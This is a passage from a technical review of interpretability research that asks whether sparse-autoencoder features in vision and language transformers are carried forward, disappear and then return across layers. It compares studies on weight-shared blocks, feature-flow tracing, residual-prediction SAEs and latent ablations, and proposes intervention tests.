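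The lowest value can show that a filter is never silent, but a low value does not show whether the filter becomes active again. Counts of 40, 0, 0, 0 and 38 have the same minimum as counts of 40, 0, 0, 0 and 0, but only the first set shows a return. Looking for a return requires keeping each image's values in order. The position within the image matters too, because a filter with equal counts at two iterations may have responded to the sky at one and to a wheel at the other.

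Even if a filter fires again at the same place, it may not detect the same thing. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated images that activate a given filter as strongly as possible at each iteration. At early iterations the filters responded to edges and textures. At later iterations the same filters, with the same weights but different input, responded to more complex patterns.

Because the input changed, a version of the network with batch normalisation also needed separate normalisation settings for every iteration. Batch normalisation rescales activations according to their mean and variance, which could change from one iteration to the next. If activations drift this much when the weights are the same, a frozen SAE can easily become unreliable in a network where every block has different weights.

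A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers that consist of a single block applied 12 or 24 times and compared them with ordinary ones of the same width and depth.

| Width of the stream | Steps or blocks | Accuracy with one shared block | Accuracy with separate blocks |
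|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 68.1% | 78.2% |
| 768 | 12 | 77.9% | 78.9% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.5% | 80.8% |

A wide model therefore loses little when all its blocks are the same. When three neurons of the middle-sized model were followed through its 12 steps, their preferred images went from simple textures to more structured patterns, as in the earlier study. Three neurons are only an illustration, but they are enough to show that the same unit doesn't always represent the same feature. An SAE latent that fires at layers 2 and 35 is even less certain to represent the same feature at both, because the surrounding weights also differ.

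Byra and colleagues also measured which parts of the shared weights matter at which step. They split each weight matrix into simple components,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where component $i$ reads the direction $v_i$ from its input and writes the direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The importance of a component at step $t$ is

$$I_{t,i} = \mathbb{E}\left|\sigma_i\,u_i^{\top} G_t\, v_i\right|,$$

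where $G_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights as used at that step. It estimates how much the loss would change if one weakened the component at that step only.

They tested these estimates by removing 60% of the components of the matrix that determines what attention copies between positions. Accuracy fell from 78% to about 54% when they chose the components separately for each step, and to about 23% when they removed the same ones at all steps. Assigning the step-specific choices to the wrong steps also lowered accuracy. This control removes the same sets of components and changes only the steps at which they are removed, so the model must depend on different components at different steps.

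Many of the kept components were important at 9 to 12 of the 12 steps, more than random selection would produce, and few were important at an intermediate number of steps. This suggests that the block uses a stable core of components at nearly every step. It is weaker evidence about return, because a component kept at steps 1, 2, 11 and 12 counts the same as one kept at steps 1 to 4. Components also compete, as in a top-k SAE, so one can drop out because others have become more important. Counting the separate runs of steps at which each component was kept, and measuring its importance in the gaps, would show whether any come back.

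### Replacing trained blocks with repeated ones

Most networks don't share weights between blocks, but their blocks could still have learned to perform similar computations. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) began, like the Pythia-12B study, with a map of the cosine similarity between layers. The maps for several vision transformers showed a few groups of neighbouring layers that resemble one another. They point out that similar states don't imply similar computations, so they tried to replace each group with one block applied repeatedly.

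Their hypothesis is that $k$ blocks are enough to reproduce the state $f_\ell(x)$ at every layer, with block $B_j$ running $n_j$ times in a row:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\|f_\ell(x) - \left(B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \cdots \circ B_1^{(n_1)}\right)(x)\right\|_F \le \varepsilon.$$

Requiring a match at every layer matters because a replacement trained only on the final output could produce that output through completely different intermediate steps.

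Jacobs and colleagues applied this to a 12-layer version of DINOv2. With two blocks, the first replaced layers 1 to 7 and the second replaced layers 8 to 12. With three blocks, the second group was split after layer 10. The new blocks were first trained to predict each of the original model's states from the correct previous state, and then trained to continue from their own output. Without the second stage, small errors built up and accuracy was 3.9%.

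The table compares the results with the original and with a smaller DINOv2 model.

| Model | Image classification (%) | Segmentation score | Error in estimating distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two repeated blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three repeated blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four repeated blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original, 12 separate blocks | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |

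Two blocks keep 96% of the original's classification accuracy, and three keep 98%. On segmentation, which assigns a category to every part of the image, two blocks keep only 83% of the original's score, and even four score lower than the smaller DINOv2. So repeated blocks preserve the overall content of an image better than its spatial detail.

The internal states also match the original states less closely than the accuracy suggests, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.7. At 0.7, about half of a state's squared length (1 − 0.49) is perpendicular to the other state. The repeated blocks also aren't identical at each step, because a small network rescales their outputs according to the layer they are imitating. In a test of the separate components, this rescaling raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%.

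Jacobs and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by replacing up to three layers of the original DINOv2 model with copies of its other layers. Accuracy held up when the copies came from the same group and collapsed when they came from a different one. The groups on the similarity map therefore correspond to differences in what the layers compute. In Pythia-12B, the same swap could test whether the layers of the "processing core" are interchangeable, or only look alike because of a large shared component.

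In smaller experiments, repeated blocks reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Part of a good fit therefore comes from the architecture, so a good fit alone does not show that training has produced reuse. The swap is harder to attribute to the architecture, and so is the finding that groups taken from the similarity map often gave clearly better results than random groups.

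Reuse of a computation also differs from the return of a feature. Suppose the first of two coordinates encodes "French", and a shared block swaps the coordinates each time it runs. The state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back to (1, 0), so a latent that reads the first coordinate is active, then inactive, then active again. If the shared block instead halves both coordinates, the feature fades and never returns, even though the same computation is repeated. If one block erases the feature and a different block writes it again, the feature returns without any reuse.

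The main DINOv2 experiment couldn't have found early computations returning near the output, because each block handles one set of consecutive layers and never runs again after them. A variant could test this by using the first block for both the earliest and the last layers, with another block in between. If this variant matched the original model's states about as well as a version with a third, independent block at the end, early and late layers would share a computation. Determining whether a feature had returned would still require measuring it in the states.

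## Whether a later feature was carried forward or written again

Measuring a feature at each layer shows where it is present, but not how it got there. If it is present near the output, the residual stream may have carried it from an early layer, or a late block may have added it.

### Adding up the contributions

The residual stream is a running sum, so we can find which block supplied a feature by measuring what each block adds along the feature's direction $u$. Suppose $u$ marks a text as French and its component is 4.0 after block 3. Block 4 contributes −3.8, block 36 contributes 3.5 and the other later blocks contribute nothing. The component falls to 0.2 after block 4 and rises to 3.7 after block 36, so block 36 wrote the feature again.

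| Block | Contribution along $u$ | Component afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 4.0 |
| 4 | −3.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 to 35 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 36 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Here the feature was written again. The first and last values, 4.0 and 3.7, would look the same if the stream had carried the feature all the way with a small loss, but the running total in the last column distinguishes the two cases.

In a second model, the component along $u$ stays at 4.0 at every layer, but the length of the stream vector grows from 10 to 100 because the blocks add vectors orthogonal to $u$. The cosine between the stream and $u$ therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.04. If a late block then cancels these additions, the length drops back to 10 and the cosine rises to 0.4 again. A measure based on cosines would show the feature returning, even though no block wrote anything along $u$.

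### Limits of the accounting

In the second case, the sum also doesn't show how strongly later blocks respond to the feature. Attention steps and MLPs read a normalised copy of the stream, so a component of 4.0 in a vector of length 100 reaches them at about a tenth of its former strength. Later blocks may hardly respond to the feature, even though the stream has carried it forward. The sum doesn't include the final normalisation either. A researcher can divide every term by the token's scaling factor, taken from the run, or use the states from before that step.

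Overlapping directions are a more serious problem. Suppose block 36 writes a feature for Belgium with a strength of 10, and its direction has a cosine of 0.35 with the direction for French. This adds 3.5 along $u$, as in the first case, even if the text is in English. Testing on texts about Belgium in other languages would reveal the error.

The direction may also have changed its meaning, as with the vector for "very" in "a very, very good film". The sum correctly attributes the late addition to a block, but that block has added a prediction that "very" will come again rather than restored the identity of the current word. Sentences in which "very" appears only once would distinguish the two cases.

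Finally, attention can copy a feature from another position. If block 4 removes the French mark only from the last token, block 36 may copy it back from an earlier token that still has it. The feature then returns at the last position, although the model never lost it. Splitting the attention output by source position would show whether this happened.

### Tracing a latent to the previous layer

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, look for the origin of a latent with separate SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. They take a latent from the stream after a layer, with decoder direction $f$, and find the most similar latent in the stream before that layer and in the output of each step. For a place $P$ with decoder directions $d_k^{P}$, all of length 1, the score is

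$$s^{P} = \max_k \; f\cdot d_k^{P}.$$

| Match in the earlier stream | Match in attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Close | None | The stream carried the feature forward |
| Close | Close | The layer processed a feature that was already there |
| None | Close | The layer created the feature |
| None | None | Unexplained |

Several latents can share a match, whereas SAE Match pairs them one-to-one. The scores depend only on the SAEs' weights, so they show where a similar direction exists but not how much a step contributed on a particular token.

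To check the scores against real text, the researchers took 1,000 samples from four collections, chose five tokens from each and recorded which matches were active in Gemma 2 2B. The scores mostly differed between the groups as expected. However, the latents in the largest group had no active match, which they attribute to sporadic firing or matching errors. The same latent could also belong to different groups on different tokens, so its origin must be established for each input.

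From about layer 16 of 26, the share of latents that came only from the earlier stream rose, and after layer 18 the share that came only from the MLP fell. One would expect the opposite if many features returned near this model's output. The large unexplained group weakens this evidence, though. The method also looks back only one layer, so a latent classed as new at layer 20 could be a feature that was present at layer 3.

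The researchers can trace a feature further back by chaining the matches, but some links are weak. In a chain about particle physics, a latent at layer 7 has a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent about data and measurements and only 0.30 with its predecessor in the residual stream, a latent about dark matter. It is debatable whether these latents are stages of one feature.

### Switching off the predecessors

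Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matched latent causes the original one to fire. At layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, they sampled up to 25 active latents for each of 175 tokens, about 13,000 cases. In each case, they subtracted the matched latent's contribution at that token, ran the rest of the layer and checked whether the original latent still fired. These tests matter because the public Gemma SAEs share a starting seed, which can raise decoder similarities without any causal link.

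Removing the most similar predecessor worked far better than removing one picked at random from the five most similar. The similarity scores therefore contain causal information. Predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence.

If a latent had several active predecessors, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to stop it from firing. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and receives 3 from the earlier stream and 2.5 from the MLP. It still fires if either one is removed. So when a latent keeps firing after a predecessor is removed, that is weak evidence that the predecessor had no effect.

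The contributions can also depend on each other. When a latent had predecessors in both the stream and the MLP output, removing the one in the stream sometimes also deactivated the one in the MLP output. In those cases, the MLP had been reinforcing a feature that it read from the stream. The MLP was in a sense writing the feature, but this does not count as a return because the feature was present throughout.

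Many latents kept firing after Laptev and colleagues had removed every predecessor they knew of. The researchers take this as a sign that their method misses some causes, such as attention to other tokens.

In a further experiment, they suppressed the theme of advanced physics in the model's text. Removing related latents at several layers worked better than removing the initial set alone. They suggest that later layers can partly repair the damage from an early edit. Alternatively, the theme may have been spread over many latents from the start. The experiment used a single prompt, about the biggest problem in theoretical physics.

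### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, separate old from new information before they train the SAE. They fit an affine map, which is a matrix $M$ plus a constant $c$, that predicts the activation at a later layer from the one at an earlier layer. The later SAE learns only from what the map leaves unexplained:

$$r = h^{B} - (M h^{A} + c).$$

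To rebuild the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's reconstruction of $r$.

It is tempting to regard the predicted part as what the stream carried forward and $r$ as what the later blocks wrote. Writing $\Delta$ for the sum of all the block outputs between the two layers, so that $h^{B} = h^{A} + \Delta$, shows why this is only half right:

$$r = \Delta - \left[(M - I)\,h^{A} + c\right].$$

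The map can reproduce the carried part exactly by copying it, so it only has to fit $\Delta$, ignoring a mild penalty on large weights. The blocks therefore wrote whatever remains in $r$, but they also wrote the part of $\Delta$ that the map predicts.

In the French example, the component is 4.0 at the early layer and 3.7 at the late layer for French texts. Suppose it is 0 at both layers for all other texts. The map then predicts the late value perfectly by multiplying the early one by 0.925, so the feature disappears from the later SAE's training data, even though block 36 wrote nearly all of the late value.

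The same tool could help detect a return if researchers compared two maps, one predicting the late layer from an early layer and the other predicting it from a middle layer. If the early layer predicts a feature better than the middle layer does, the feature has become harder to read in between and then recovered. Poduval and colleagues fit maps only between consecutive layers of their selection, which in Pythia-1.4B is layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 out of 24. This leaves out the final layers, where the Pythia-12B study reported the clearest return.

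### Results of ReSAE on Pythia-1.4B

Poduval and colleagues compared their SAEs with ordinary ones that had the same 65,536 latents per layer. They fitted the maps on 500,000 tokens and trained the SAEs on 500 million, with k between 40 and 320.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, over all values of k | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Average of each decoder direction's highest cosine with another, k = 80 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
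| Classification with five latents, k = 40 | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Removing a misleading attribute, k = 160 | 0.035 | −0.022 |

The ReSAEs explained less variance but preserved the model's predictions better. When the researchers replaced all four layers with reconstructions of the original activations, the ReSAEs had the lower prediction loss at every k. At k = 320 their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. In a harder test, where each SAE received activations that the earlier replacements had already altered, ordinary SAEs did better at very low k and ReSAEs did better at k = 160 and 320.

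With ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers together did much less damage than the total from replacing each one separately. We would expect this if the layers contain much of the same information, since that information can be lost only once. With ReSAEs, the damage was closer to additive from k = 80 upwards. The overlap between layers is consistent with features persisting, but it would also occur if a block removed a feature and wrote it back.

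Poduval and colleagues conclude that their SAEs devote more capacity to what the next layers use. The dominant component that Delisle and Tan bypassed in the same model could explain part of the gain. If the map predicts that component, the map would remove it from the training data, much as a bypass does. Comparing these SAEs with bypassed ones would show how much of the gain remains.

The last row of the table covers a test where the aim is to erase an attribute that a classifier wrongly relies on without harming the rest of the task. Ordinary SAEs scored higher than ReSAEs at every k, which is a reason for caution in deletion experiments. The researchers suggest that deleting ReSAE latents at several layers can also remove useful information.

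### Deleting latents that stand for one word

Latents for single words are a convenient test case because their meaning is easy to check. Cho and colleagues first asked whether such latents keep their meaning when their direction persists into the next layer. They scored persistence by how many standard deviations a pair's similarity lay above that of random pairs. To compare meanings, they used a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar the latents' written descriptions were.

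| Model | Description similarity, high-persistence pairs | Description similarity, low-persistence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.682 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The high-persistence pairs in GPT-2 scored above 50 and the low-persistence pairs below 5. Most of the high-scoring pairs stood for names, such as "Cruz" and "Matt" at layers 5 and 6. Cosines between random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so even two identical directions, with a cosine of 1, would score only 28 against them. Scores above 50 must have come from a comparison with a narrower distribution, so the scores are best treated as a ranking.

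A stable direction is therefore a good sign of a stable meaning between neighbouring layers, at least for words, but it is much less informative across the full depth of the network. In GPT-2, 91% of the single-word latents are at layer 0, and about 87% of all layer 0 latents have no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3.

The researchers then deleted single-word latents wherever they fired and measured the model's output score for the same word. The score fell significantly more than when they deleted control latents of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. In Gemma 2 2B with its public SAEs, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Early deletions mainly affected the layers that followed. In total, they disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late deletions did.

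These results show that the deletions affect the output, but they are weaker evidence that the model depends on the latents. At the word "Manhattan", the test measures how strongly the model predicts that the next word is also "Manhattan", which it rarely is. The effect on the model's prediction of the correct next word would be more relevant.

Geometry also accounts for part of the fall, because the researchers selected latents whose decoder directions resemble the word's input vector. To check this, they compared these single-word latents with other latents whose directions came as close to that vector as possible. The single-word latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine settings. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the fall was 1.91 for the single-word latents and 1.32 for the others, so even less closely aligned latents produced a large part of the effect.

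Cho and colleagues measured the word's rank at the layer of the deletion, before any later block had run, so the high recovery rate with LlamaScope doesn't show that later blocks wrote the word again. The word kept its rank because the rest of the stream still supported it. To detect rewriting, one would have to follow the rank through the later layers and find the block at which it recovers.

### Training latents to predict the next layer's latents

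Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, make the link between layers part of the training. The active latents at layer $t$ produce a prediction of the next activation, and the next layer's encoder turns this into predicted latents $\hat{z}^{t+1}$. Training minimises their distance from the actual ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{z}^{t+1} - z^{t+1}\|_2^2.$$

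It starts at the last layer, which learns to reproduce the model's output distribution, and works back to the first.

The researchers measured correspondence by multiplying each layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder, which gives a weight from every latent to every latent one layer later. On average over eight models, the five largest weights made up 54% of a latent's total, compared with 20 to 24% for ordinary SAEs. This evidence is partly circular, because the training rewards latents that predict their successors. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the interventions as the main independent evidence.

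Two controls show that the concentration of weights is weak evidence by itself. A freely learned map between the latents of neighbouring layers reached 77%, but the latents' scores at one layer explained only 31% of the variance in the scores at the next. Assuming that the activation doesn't change gave 32%, and the full method gave 59%. Some of the correspondence therefore arises because the stream changes slowly.

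In the ablations, the researchers set the one, two, four or eight strongest latents at a layer to zero and measured how far the output distribution moved. It moved by 0.216 on average, compared with 0.185 for SAEs trained directly on the model's output. In GPT-2 Large, zeroing the strongest latents moved it by 0.229, while zeroing others matched for strength moved it by 0.151.

The strongest latents clearly affect the output, but the ablations don't test the links between layers. In one example, Kaneko and colleagues follow a latent for praise, such as "highly recommended", from layer 14 to layer 17 of GPT-2 Large. A direct test would be to delete it at layer 14 and check whether its successor at layer 15 stops firing. The training could also link two different features that often occur together, as a crosscoder can. And links between neighbouring layers can't follow a feature that disappears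 and returns at a later layer.

### Removing the feature early and blocking it late

A claim that a feature returns needs two interventions on inputs where the latent fires early, falls silent and fires again. The first removes the feature at an early layer and lets the model run on:

$$h^{A} \leftarrow h^{A} - (u\cdot h^{A})\,u.$$

The first intervention, which removes the feature at the early layer, should cover every position in the text, since attention could otherwise copy the feature from another token. The second intervention leaves the early layer unchanged and removes the feature from what the late block adds, by subtracting $(u\cdot m^{B})\,u$ from the MLP output and doing the same for attention. In the French example, the component along $u$ would then stay at 0.2 instead of rising to 3.7.

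| What the model does | Late latent after early removal | Late latent after blocking the late block |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the feature forward | Silent | Fires |
| Removes the feature and restores it from a copy of the early information | Silent | Silent |
| Removes the feature and works it out again from other information | Fires | Silent |
| Writes a different feature along the same direction | Fires | Silent |

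The last two rows look the same, so telling them apart requires inputs on which the two features activate differently, as with "very". The effect on the output has to be checked separately. If blocking the late block stops the latent from activating but leaves the predictions unchanged, the model wrote the feature without using it. The output comparison that Li used between seeds could also show whether the early removal changes the predictions in the same way as blocking the late block.

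Both interventions can mislead. If block 4 subtracts 3.8 from every text, French or not, removing the feature beforehand leaves a component of −3.8, which could turn off the late latent for the wrong reason. Removing the feature early can also make the model compensate in ways it doesn't on ordinary text. The late contribution should therefore also be visible in an unedited run. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

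Researchers have carried out parts of this test.

| Intervention | Study | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Removing predecessors from the stream and from attention and MLP outputs, then checking the latent at the end of the layer | Laptev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, at three layers |
| Deleting single-word latents, then measuring later layers and the output | Cho and colleagues | Five Gemma and Llama-based models at nearly all layers, GPT-2 small at one |
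| Deleting the strongest latents at one layer, then measuring the output | Kaneko and colleagues | Eight models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B |
| Replacing four to seven layers together, then measuring the output | Poduval and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B |

The experiment on Gemma 2 2B comes closest to answering this, because it removes a feature from the earlier stream and also blocks the steps that write it. But it does both within a single layer, so it doesn't test a feature that disappears and returns at a later layer. None of the four studies removes a feature before the layers where it is absent and also blocks the steps that write it after them, and none includes Pythia-12B.
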